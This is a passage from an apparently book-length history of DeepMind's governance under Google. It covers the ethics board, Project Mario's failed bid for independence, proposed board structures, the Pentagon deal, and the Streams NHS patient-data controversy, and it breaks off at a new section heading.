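Hassabis was furious. The *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. But Musk was already angry about losing DeepMind and alarmed by Page's views. The dinner with Sam Altman that led to OpenAI took place within weeks of the birthday party, at about the same time as the board meeting. Musk might well have started a rival lab even if the board had never met.

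It is unclear what happened to the board later. In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis describes an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and says that their names will probably come out "shortly". "Internal" is an odd description of a group that had included Musk and Hoffman. Hassabis was also trying to set up an external board that several technology companies would share. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) says that the board convened in early 2016, which doesn't match the date of the SpaceX meeting. Google may have replaced the first board with a new one, or reporters who hadn't heard about the SpaceX meeting may have mistaken a later meeting for the first.

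Either way, in January 2017 DeepMind still wouldn't tell Hurn who the board's members were or whether they had met. That October it launched an Ethics and Society unit to study the effects of AI, but this was not the board Google had promised. When Hodson wrote about the lab in 2019, the board's membership was still secret.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson wrote that in the year before the purchase, both parties signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drawn up. By his account, it gave a governing panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever the lab might create it. Hodson also says the deal prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

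Hodson attributes the contract to "a person familiar with the transaction". The same person told him that the board was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous technology. Another source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. Hodson spoke to 25 people for the article, but not all of them necessarily confirmed the agreement. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about it, saying only that ethics oversight and governance had been a priority "from the earliest days". DeepMind could have denied the story if there were no such contract, so its refusal slightly favours Hodson's account, though companies often decline to discuss contracts.

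If the account is right, the board had a much larger role than most people supposed. It would have decided what happened to AGI, possibly against the wishes of the company that had paid for it, whereas an ordinary ethics board only gives managers advice they can ignore.

This board also sounds less independent than the one in other accounts. Metz and colleagues describe the founders' condition as oversight by an independent board of technologists and ethicists. A board that included all three founders might be independent of Google's managers, but not of DeepMind. That could be enough for someone worried about Google, but it gives no protection against the founders' own mistakes or their wish to be first to build AGI.

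Someone would also have to decide when a system counted as AGI and which parts of it were "core", and Hodson doesn't say who. Until then, Google could presumably put DeepMind's research into its products without the board having any say. A lab is more likely to approach AGI through a series of better products than to announce it on a particular day, so if the board waited for an undisputed AGI, the technology it was supposed to control might already be in use across Google.

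### Was there a good reason for the secrecy?

Part of the case for secrecy is commercial. The law firm CMS warns in *What is an AI ethics board* that a publicly accountable board will reveal confidential information, which creates security risks and helps competitors. The SpaceX meeting suggests this worry was reasonable, since two of the people invited to hear DeepMind's plans later backed a rival. Board members might also speak more frankly in private, and Hodson reports that DeepMind was anxious not to scare the public with talk of AGI.

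DeepMind could also say that it had little to disclose yet. Hassabis said in 2016 that its engineers didn't need ethics advice when planning experiments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warns that AI could destroy humanity, thought the board was worth having anyway. He told The Guardian, as quoted in Spiria's *Artificial Intelligence*, that an organisation trying to solve intelligence should have a process for thinking about what success would mean, even if success was a long way off.

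These are good reasons to keep research plans and discussions private, but they don't explain why Google couldn't say who was on the board, what it was for, or whether it could overrule anyone. That information wouldn't have helped a competitor build anything. Outsiders could have used the names to check for conflicts of interest, and there were some serious ones at SpaceX.

Google had also shown that it could be more open. In 2014 it set up a council to advise it on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove results about them. Mizroch pointed out that Google published the council's membership and opened its meetings. Two Google executives led the council, so it was hardly independent, but people could see this and criticize it.

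### Who could hold Google to the terms?

Google made these promises to DeepMind's founders, or to the company they were selling, and not to the public. The terms may have been meant to benefit humanity, but the public could not read them, and outsiders learned of the ethics board in January 2014 only because of the leak.

Only the founders, the board members and Google itself could therefore check whether Google kept its word. Hodson mentions strict non-disclosure agreements covering current and former researchers, so an employee who suspected a breach would have found it hard to say so in public.

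Enforcement depended on who had signed. A contract with DeepMind alone would have lost most of its force once Google owned the company. Founders who had signed in their own names could have gone to court, but they would have been suing their employer, which supplied all their computing power, and part of their money from the sale depended on their staying. Hodson reports that founders and early employees could leave with that money only after several years, and one source told him that Alphabet had extended the founders' wait by two years. A well-drafted agreement might have addressed some of these problems, for example by giving the Ethics Board a veto over amendments, but no published account describes such a clause.

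The founders' practical leverage came from their staff. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google wouldn't have wanted them to leave for Facebook or Apple, so it had a reason to keep the founders happy whatever the contract said. This leverage could shrink as researchers left for other labs or came to depend on Google's computers, and it protected the public only on issues the founders were willing to fight over.

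The founders apparently didn't think the terms were enough. According to Axios, their lawyers and bankers later spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go.

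## Why did DeepMind fail to win independence from Google?

The founders' campaign to loosen Google's control, known internally as Project Mario, lasted about six years. It produced term sheets in 2016 and 2018. A term sheet is a short document that lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. Neither led to a contract, and in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over.

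Mallaby gives the fullest account in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended, and in 2025 people who knew about the talks described other parts of them to reporters. The accounts mostly agree but differ on how the campaign began.

DeepMind has never denied that the talks took place. The Verge's summary of the Journal's story, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), adds a statement from the lab that it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group". This statement understates Project Mario, since DeepMind's leaders had at one point told their staff that they planned to break away.

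The founders' push for independence is a little odd if the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was as strong as Hodson's source claimed, because it would already have given them legal control over any AGI they built. Perhaps they also wanted control over the systems that would come before AGI, or doubted that the agreement would hold once AGI was worth fighting over.

### Six years of talks

The creation of Alphabet in 2015 gave DeepMind's founders a chance to seek independence from Google, because a holding company can own a business that Google's managers don't run. According to Mallaby, DeepMind received an offer that year to become a separate Alphabet company.

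Three people familiar with the effort gave reporters a different account, in which Hassabis asked for a standalone company and Alphabet executives, including then chief financial officer Ruth Porat, refused. The executives argued that AI was too strategic to spin off. They also rejected a comparison with Google's self-driving car project, which soon became a separate company called Waymo, because that project could expect many kinds of customers while DeepMind had only Google.

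Both versions could be true if Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, liked the idea more than his colleagues did. Hodson called Page DeepMind's sympathiser at the highest level and reported that Page once said he built Google solely to found an AI company.

Becoming an Alphabet company would have moved DeepMind further from Google's product managers, but Alphabet would still have owned all of it. The founders also wanted limits on Alphabet's control, and by 2016 they had a term sheet. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected that AI was central to Google's products. His objection would grow stronger as DeepMind's research improved.

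They then looked for money elsewhere. Mallaby describes a plan to raise $5 billion, towards which Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn pledged $1 billion. Google had bought the lab for well under $1 billion, but DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019 alone, and at that rate $5 billion would have covered its losses for seven or eight years. Its costs then rose steeply. Company filings show that it used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses in the five years to 2024, a rate at which $5 billion would have lasted less than three years.

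Even with the $5 billion, the founders couldn't buy DeepMind unless Google agreed to sell. But the money could make a threat to leave more believable, since they could have used it to hire DeepMind's researchers into a new company.

In 2017 Hassabis and other leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google, according to three people familiar with the event. This is probably the announcement that Mallaby says they later had to withdraw. Withdrawing it must have been awkward, because the staff now knew that their leaders wanted to leave and that Google had not agreed.

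Hassabis also looked for achievements that would strengthen DeepMind's position, people aware of his efforts said. He told staff to choose problems so big that solving them could win a Nobel Prize. Such success could bring favourable publicity, which Hodson had listed in 2019 as one of DeepMind's sources of leverage over Google, though one the lab constantly had to renew. AlphaFold was good science whatever the motive, but it seems DeepMind's leaders also hoped such work would help them become independent of Google.

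A second term sheet in 2018 included $15 billion in funding over ten years. At $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss, the funding would have looked generous at the time. But DeepMind used about $1.9 billion a year between 2020 and 2024, so under the deal it might have had to ask Google for more money well before the ten years were up.

The 2018 deal also collapsed. The founders' position worsened in December 2019, when Page stepped down and Pichai, who had objected to independence, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google.

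DeepMind's founders had asked for people outside Google to have a say in what happened to their technology. When the talks ended in 2021, the Journal reported that a board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work instead. Parmy Olson, who wrote the story, identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board.

### The 3-3-3 board

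One design discussed in the talks was a nine-seat board, with three seats for DeepMind, three for Alphabet, and three for people from outside both companies.

Suppose this board decides by simple majority, so that five votes win. DeepMind has built a new model and wants six more months to test it, while Alphabet wants to launch it now. If each company's members vote together, the outcome depends on the outsiders:

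| Outside members who back DeepMind | Votes to delay | Votes to launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | Launch |
| One | 4 | 5 | Launch |
| Two | 5 | 4 | Delay |
| Three | 6 | 3 | Delay |

Neither company can win without persuading two outside members. This limits Alphabet, which as the owner could otherwise order the launch. It limits DeepMind just as much, so Hassabis could not have counted on getting his way either.

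The three outside members could not change the outcome if DeepMind and Alphabet agreed, because the two companies would have six votes between them. So the board could settle a dispute between the lab and its owner, but it would give the public little protection from a mistake both supported. They might support the same mistake if they were racing a competitor to AGI.

A lot also depends on who picks the three outside members. If each is equally likely to side with either company, Alphabet wins half of the disputed votes. If one always sides with Alphabet, then Alphabet needs only one of the other two, and it wins three-quarters of them. A single friendly appointment would therefore make a large difference, and it wouldn't require breaking any rules.

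Even a fair board would have had trouble controlling DeepMind's funding. If it had voted for the delay, Alphabet could have complied and then offered DeepMind fewer computers the next year. A ten-year funding commitment, like the one in the 2018 term sheet, would have made this harder.

### The global interest company

The other design went further. The founders called it a global interest company, and it would have had a charter and no shareholders.

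Shareholders own an ordinary company and can usually replace its directors, collect its profits as dividends and sell it to someone else. A DeepMind without shareholders would have had no such owners, and its directors would have been bound by the purpose in its charter. The Journal's sources described a similar plan, a company with the same legal structure as a nonprofit. In Britain that often means a company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shareholders.

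A licence would have linked the new company to Google. Presumably Google would have paid for the right to use DeepMind's technology in its products, and DeepMind would have used the money for research. Alphabet would have had no vote in the dispute over the new model, so DeepMind's directors could have decided on the extra six months by themselves. Google would have had to wait unless the licence entitled it to the model sooner.

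The licence would therefore have mattered as much as the charter. If it covered everything DeepMind made, Google could have used an AGI commercially without owning the company that built it. Excluding AGI would have required the two sides to agree on a definition of it, with billions of dollars at stake for both. Even if the charter had freed DeepMind from Google, its only shareholder, DeepMind would still have depended on Google for money, because all of its revenue came from other Alphabet businesses.

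Raising money elsewhere would not have been easy. A company without shares cannot give investors a stake, so unless the founders offered some other kind of return, Hoffman's $1 billion would have been close to a donation.

This design also leaves open who would have checked the founders. Directors who answer to a charter have to interpret it, and "benefit humanity" can mean almost anything. Shareholders are an imperfect check on managers, but they at least notice when managers waste money. A global interest company would have needed members or outside directors willing to overrule Hassabis, but much of the plan's appeal to the people who worked for him must have been that he would be in charge.

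### The case on each side

The founders' main argument was that no single company should control technology as powerful as what they were trying to build. Several people who know about Hassabis's campaign said he believed that only a DeepMind free of Google's profit motive could ensure that AI was developed responsibly.

Page might have been an excellent owner in 2015, but the founders expected AGI to take decades and couldn't know who would run Alphabet by then. An independent governance structure would have outlasted any one executive. The founders also had some reason to think commercial pressure would grow, since Google was covering the lab's losses and would eventually want something back.

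People who know Hassabis said his wish for independence comes partly from a belief that he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. If so, he may be right, but leaders of other labs believe the same of themselves. Elon Musk didn't trust Hassabis to develop AI safely. In a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, Musk wrote that DeepMind wanted to build "one mind to rule the world".

Google also had reasonable grounds for keeping control. It had bought the whole company and paid for years of losses. According to the Journal, it told the founders that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after so much investment. AI was becoming important to search, advertising and almost everything else Google sold, and giving up control would have meant depending on a supplier that could withhold it. Alphabet's directors would also have had to explain to shareholders why they had given away a valuable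 business and promised to fund it.

Money also caused some friction. Before the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol, Hassabis promised the winner $1 million without getting Google's approval, according to one person familiar with the lab's finances. AlphaGo won and the money went to charity. The sum was trivial for Google, but Alphabet's finance staff had to scramble to send it, and they probably had greater concerns about the $15 billion.

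Google could already use everything DeepMind made, and either design would have taken away some of those rights. It therefore had no commercial reason to sign unless it expected to lose the researchers otherwise. A good licence might still have earned Google a great deal, so The Verge's article went too far in concluding that Google couldn't give DeepMind anything like nonprofit status and still get a worthwhile return.

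So the founders still depended on the threat of leaving with their staff, but that threat had weaknesses. They could not have taken the software with them, and Hodson thought in 2019 that Hassabis was too focused on his work to leave. Google also had Google Brain, whose researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. Losing DeepMind would have hurt Google badly, but Google could have continued its AI work.

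### Google's fear of outside directors

Google also worried that outside directors would serve their own interests. A professor on the board might care most about academic reputation, and a former politician about favourable headlines. Nobody would have elected these people, and they would have lost little if Google's business suffered. Yet under the 3-3-3 design, they would have decided every dispute between Google and DeepMind.

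Mallaby connects this fear to an embarrassing episode in spring 2019. On 26 March, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote that its eight members would consider difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

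Google had deliberately chosen a mixed group. It included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of digital ethics; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; and the head of a start-up that worked on automation for defence and energy. The most controversial member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

Within a week, one person had declined to join and Google staff had started a petition against another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The petition called for James's removal because of her views, and Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) reported that thousands of Google employees and others had signed it. Mallaby gives more weight to critics on social media and says several people withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after the announcement,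 saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

The council's collapse is weak evidence for what Google feared, because the members hadn't done any work yet and so had no chance to put their own interests first. Google had also picked all of them, and they would only have given advice. The episode came too late to explain Pichai's objection to the 2016 term sheet or anything Google said about the 2018 one, though it may have made the company less willing to try again.

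It is better evidence for a different worry, that Google could not appoint outsiders to anything important without a public fight over who they were. A board with power over AGI would have attracted far more attention than an advisory council, and people would have argued about its three outside members much as Americans argue about Supreme Court nominees. Some of that would have been healthy, since a board that acts for humanity should probably have to face the public's opinion of its members. But the arguments would have made it hard to run a company.

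The SpaceX meeting in 2015 supports Google's fear much better, because Musk and Hoffman went on to back OpenAI. Google had good reason to take that seriously. Still, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to choose people who don't have one, or to exclude them from the decisions it affects. Alphabet's three directors would have had a conflict too, since they would have worked for a company that profits from launching products early.

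### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis no longer thinks that Project Mario was the right approach. He told Mallaby that a "trustless" structure was unrealistic and that he could do more with influence inside Google. "Trustless" is a computing term for systems, such as Bitcoin, that let strangers deal with each other without trusting anyone. Project Mario was a similar attempt to set rules that would keep AGI safe even if Google's leaders turned out to be greedy or careless.

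There are good reasons for his view. A charter written in 2016 would have had to cover technology that didn't exist yet, and it would probably have missed a lot. Its drafters could hardly have guessed, for example, that chatbots would become the AI industry's main product. An executive whom Pichai trusts can deal with new problems as they come up and raise them before the company has decided what to do. A board that meets a few times a year usually learns of decisions late and relies on managers for information.

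An independent DeepMind would also have controlled only its own work. Google could have kept building AI with Google Brain, under whatever safety rules it liked. By staying, Hassabis eventually took charge of nearly all of Google's AI research, which gave him influence over far more systems than any DeepMind charter could have covered. His influence sometimes produced what the founders had hoped for, as when Google's executives agreed to release AlphaFold 2 for free without a board forcing them to.

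OpenAI's experience also supports his argument. OpenAI had roughly the structure that DeepMind's founders wanted, with a nonprofit board that controlled the business and had no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't make the staff stay.

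But Hassabis's verdict warrants caution. He reached it after DeepMind had lost its bid for independence, when influence inside Google was what he had left. He is also judging an arrangement in which he held the influence. Others might have been less reassured that the safety of AGI rested on his relationship with Pichai.

Around 2019, Hassabis turned down an arrangement based on trust that OpenAI had proposed to DeepMind. Under the proposal, if either lab came close to AGI, it would tell the other, and the two teams would then work together so that neither had to cut corners on safety. Four people familiar with the episode described the offer, and two of them said an OpenAI executive made it over dinner in Silicon Valley. Hassabis preferred to let DeepMind carry on alone. He may have had good reasons to distrust OpenAI, given how it started, but his case for trust seems to apply mainly to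 organisations in which he has a senior position.

### When the trusted person loses the argument

The minutes record a director's vote even when the director loses, and a director who thinks the decision breaks the charter may be able to challenge it. But an executive who relies on influence can lose an argument without anyone outside the room knowing it took place.

Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon is the best recent test. It lets the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to stop it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his 25-page proposal of contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered instead. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff.

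In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, a shorter version of his story published in Transformer, Turner adds that fairly junior staff reviewed the proposal first and that the senior staff never got back to him. Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 one night, because Google hadn't announced it internally.

This is one person's account, and Turner was angry with the company when he wrote it. It also doesn't show that Google overruled Hassabis. He may have argued against the deal in private and lost, got some of its terms changed, or agreed with it. Nobody outside a small group can tell which, which is a serious weakness in relying on influence. If Hassabis objected and lost, his influence was not enough to keep a restriction he had once made a condition of selling his company. If he didn't object, acting on the founders'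 original worry about military use depended on his continuing to share it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, called the outcome "a cautionary tale" in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

Turner himself had relied on personal influence. He reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but that it might care about losing ten people it couldn't easily replace, or perhaps just Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist. Dean publicly signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, a rival lab that had refused to drop its own limits on military use. But Turner doesn't think Dean ever used his full leverage to stop Google's deal. A valued executive's strongest threat is to resign, but it works only once, so there is always a reason to save it for something more important.

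A 3-3-3 board might not have stopped the deal either. Alphabet's three members would presumably have voted for it, and two of the outsiders might have thought that a democratic government should have access to the best AI. But the board would have had to consider the deal before Google signed it, and opponents like Turner would have known whom to persuade.

### When the trusted person leaves

Influence is also easier to lose than a board seat, as DeepMind had already learned when Page stepped down in 2019. Pichai wasn't bound by anything Page might have privately promised or been inclined to allow, and the talks were over within a year and a half.

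The same thing could happen to whatever Hassabis has won since. He stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, and he and Pichai described his remaining role in the lab as advising its leaders. One engineer said in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson said that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, which may well be true, but this is another promise that Google can change by itself.

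Pichai may still listen to Hassabis for years, since an adviser with a Nobel Prize is hard to ignore. Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, may want the same things. But Hassabis can't pass on the trust he built with Google's leaders the way a retiring director passes on a board seat. Kavukcuoglu will have to earn the trust of Pichai, who as chief executive can replace him.

Hassabis doesn't think trust is enough for the industry as a whole. In July 2026, three weeks before his change of role, he called for a US standards body for the most advanced AI (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). According to Mowshowitz, he wants it to be part of the US government and to resemble FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

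This fits with his verdict on Project Mario. A charter for DeepMind alone would have slowed one lab while its competitors carried on, whereas a regulator could hold all the American labs to the same rules. Regulation would also avoid the problem that defeated the founders, because Congress could require concessions from Google without its agreement.

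## What happened to DeepMind's promises about patient data?

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating with Google for independence, the lab was assuring the British public that it already operated separately from the company. These assurances mattered most in healthcare, because DeepMind had received hospital records on about 1.6 million people in 2015.

DeepMind Health, the division responsible for this work, opened in February 2016 under Suleyman. It was the first public test of whether the lab could pursue its mission inside Google by running a service that hospitals and patients would rely on. Suleyman said the lab had considered food distribution, transport and drug discovery, but felt it could contribute most in healthcare. His explanation appears in the first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outsiders he had invited to scrutinise the division.

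### Streams and the Royal Free

In July 2015, clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals for the National Health Service (NHS), approached DeepMind, and together they worked on acute kidney injury, sudden damage that stops the kidneys working properly. It affects 13 to 18% of people admitted to hospital and can be fatal, but has few or no early symptoms. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Hospitals already measured creatinine, but busy doctors sometimes saw the results hours or days late.

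DeepMind built Streams, an app that sent test results to clinicians' phones. A standard NHS formula compared each new creatinine reading with the patient's earlier level. If the creatinine level had risen too far, Streams alerted a specialist and showed the patient's history. Streams did not use AI, though DeepMind hoped to add it later.

DeepMind tested the app on real records. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the Royal Free signed the agreement, dated 30 September 2015, with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. In October and November the trust transferred five years of identifiable information on 1.6 million patients.

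The records covered far more than kidney tests. medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns for medical privacy, found that the agreement also listed inpatient stays, critical care and emergency visits. DeepMind had a fair reason to hold some data on people with healthy kidneys, because the formula needs an earlier reading for anyone who might fall ill. It is harder to see why a kidney alert needed five years of emergency visits. The agreement's stated reason was "service evaluation and audit".

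Neither side publicised the project at first. In April 2016 Hodson revealed the scale of the data transfer in New Scientist. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, then investigated for about a year.

On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. In a press release reproduced in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), it criticised the trust for not adequately informing patients about the use of their data in the test. The ICO also wasn't satisfied that the trust had a legal basis for using the records this way.

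The trust didn't have to pay a fine. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's commentary *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), a fine would have required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The trust did have to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would protect confidentiality, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017). The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital's use of Streams at that time was lawful but needed some improvements.

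The ICO ruled against the hospital trust, the Royal Free, although The Verge (2018) later described the ruling as one against DeepMind. Under data protection law, a "controller" decides how to use personal data and a "processor" handles it on the controller's instructions. The ICO accepted that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind only the processor.

DeepMind still accepted some of the blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the lab had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a technology company working in health. They added, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

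### What exactly did DeepMind promise?

DeepMind's promise to keep patient data apart from Google came in several versions:

- In 2016 the BBC reported that DeepMind was ensuring that Streams data "isn't shared with Google". Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* recalls the report.
- Suleyman also wrote a blog post at about that time, which ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018) quotes. He said that "DeepMind operates autonomously from Google" and that "at no stage" would patient data "ever be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".
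- By June 2018 DeepMind Health's website promised that "data will never be connected to Google accounts or services".

The BBC's version of the promise would give Google no access to patient records. The other two versions could allow Google to hold the records as long as nobody combined them with its other data, such as information from a patient's Gmail account. Suleyman's version also depended on DeepMind staying autonomous.

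The hospitals' contracts gave them firmer protection. In November 2016, DeepMind Technologies and the Royal Free signed a new contract to replace the Royal Free's agreement with Google UK. It specified in much more detail what DeepMind could do with the data, and DeepMind published it with a few redactions. DeepMind made similar agreements with other hospitals.

### The Independent Review Panel

Suleyman personally chose the panel's nine members, who included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. Members worked unpaid at first, but DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts and let it overspend by about £9,000 in the first year.

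In return, they had to publish an annual report. They signed no secrecy agreements and could talk to the press, read the unredacted hospital contracts, and choose experts without DeepMind's approval. This arrangement was far more open than the ethics board from the 2014 terms, whose members Google had never named.

The panel hired security analysts, who visited the data centre and tested the software. They found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one moderate. A lawyer found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its agreements with the Royal Free. In the 2017 report, the panel concluded that, as far as it could tell, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google.

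In the second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet told the division to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive wanted to change course. It also asked whether anyone could rely on the website's promise. A breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud service, which the panel considered secure, but some people might think this already "connected" the data to Google.

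Huppert said in BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) that Suleyman had offered assurances about DeepMind's independence from Alphabet and Google. The panel still recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments reliable even if its leaders left or its owners decided otherwise.

Mallaby is more sceptical of the panel, and argues that it had a reason to criticise DeepMind because criticism made it look independent. The members knew they had to look independent, and wrote in 2017 that they would deserve no public trust if people saw them as "uncritical cheerleaders". But both reports also contain a lot of praise, including for data security and work with patients, which a panel trying to look tough might have left out. The members' motives also matter less than whether they were right, and their worry about Alphabet came true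 within five months.

The panel's main weakness was that it could only publish its concerns. It was also becoming more dependent on DeepMind. By mid-2018 it and DeepMind had agreed on a fee of £6,157 a year for each member, and the head of DeepMind's applied division, then Suleyman, had the final say on new appointments.

### Google takes over

On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They wanted to turn the app into an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors "everywhere", and said that access to Google's scale was one reason for selling DeepMind in 2014. They also wrote that patient data would remain under the hospitals' "strict control".

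The panel closed as a result. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the reason given was that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity", and the work was now becoming global. This is a poor reason, because the panel's main worry had been Google's influence over the division, and Google was about to take full control of it. If the work was growing, Google could have kept the panel and added members from other countries.

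A DeepMind spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the existing contracts were "still in force and unchanged". That was true in November 2018, but the transfer required new contracts, and Google had to ask each hospital to agree, which took ten months. In September 2019 the Royal Free signed agreements with Google Health UK to replace those with DeepMind, according to a later note on a Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust (2016) announcement. Imperial College Healthcare and the Taunton and Somerset trust also continued using Streams, and Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals continued their research partnerships.

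Of the six hospital trusts involved, only Yeovil District Hospital declined, saying it didn't need Streams at the time. The others had a real choice, and DeepMind (2019) said it had given them time to ask questions and decide. But a hospital that liked Streams and distrusted Google couldn't stay with DeepMind, because the whole team was leaving.

Google retired Streams in August 2021, less than two years after the transfer. The company says in MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that it made this decision before reorganising its health division. The Royal Free's original five-year partnership would have ended that November. But Google's scale had been the main argument for moving Streams to the company, and the app never became the assistant for clinicians everywhere that Hassabis and his colleagues had described.

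### Did Streams help patients?

DeepMind's early figures were promising but weak. Within weeks of the 2017 launch, nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day. Before the launch, Suleyman (2016) had predicted in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology* that a fully built version would free more than half a million hours a year for patient care at the Royal Free alone.

Better evidence came in 2019, when researchers led from University College London published a peer-reviewed evaluation. They compared emergency patients at the Royal Free before and after it introduced Streams, and compared patients' outcomes with those at another hospital. The share of kidney injuries that staff missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3%. Care cost about £2,000 less per patient, not counting the technology. But the researchers found no significant immediate improvement in survival or recovery of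 kidney function.

The Royal Free had also set up a specialist team to respond to the alerts, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the app. Streams seems to have helped staff notice a dangerous condition and saved the hospital money. Those benefits are worthwhile, but they are much less than saving lives, as DeepMind and the trust had talked about. However, a study of one hospital over several months could easily miss a small effect on deaths.

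### Did DeepMind break its promise?

The day after the 2018 announcement, The Next Web (2018) quoted Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University, as saying that DeepMind had "repeatedly, unconditionally promised" never to connect people's health data to Google and was now doing exactly that. She called it "trust demolition".

DeepMind argued in its defence that the hospitals still controlled the data and that nothing about its use had changed. The company also told Computer Weekly that it would keep patient data "strictly separate" from other Google projects and products. No evidence has emerged that Google linked the records to anyone's account or used them for advertising.

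Powles has the better case on the wording. Suleyman had promised that patient data would never be associated with Google products, and Streams became a Google product. The health team also stopped operating autonomously from Google. But many patients probably cared most about whether Google would add their medical history to what it already knew about them, and the company appears to have kept its word on that. Business Standard reported that some critics feared Google might later change its mind and combine the records with data from its search engine and Gmail.

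Patients could do little if a promise was broken. Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people, claiming that the companies had misused their private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

Prismall had brought a single claim for all 1.6 million people, so it had to rest on what they all had in common. Some records contained very little, and some patients had made their own medical problems public. The courts held that a person with the weakest possible case had no realistic prospect of winning, so the claim for the whole group failed. The courts did not decide whether the transfer had wronged patients with more sensitive records.

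The hospitals were in a stronger position because they had contracts. Google needed their agreement to take over, and Yeovil could refuse. The contracts protected the data fairly well but could not keep DeepMind Health separate from Google. DeepMind could promise how its staff would handle patient records, but Google owned the lab and could move those staff out of it.

DeepMind's promise to keep its distance from Google would have been reliable only if Google or Alphabet had made it too, preferably in the hospitals' contracts. In June 2018 the panel had urged DeepMind to entrench its separation from Alphabet "more robustly". By November the Streams team was moving to Google.

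## What did the 2023 merger change?

The Streams transfer took one team out of DeepMind. On 20 April 2023, Google merged the rest of the lab with Google Brain, which was based at the company's California headquarters. The new unit, Google DeepMind, would do research and build the models that Google's products depend on.

Google was reacting to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and Nolan recalls that Google soon declared a "code red" because of the threat to its search business. This was embarrassing because ChatGPT used the transformer, which Google's own researchers had invented. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. They added that the rush to release AI products had demoralised some Google workers, who said the company was compromising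 on misinformation and other harms.

Alphabet had started to treat DeepMind as part of its main business two months before the merger. In February 2023, it said it would stop counting the lab among its "other bets" and include it in corporate costs, because other parts of the company were using DeepMind's technology.

### What Pichai and Hassabis said it was for

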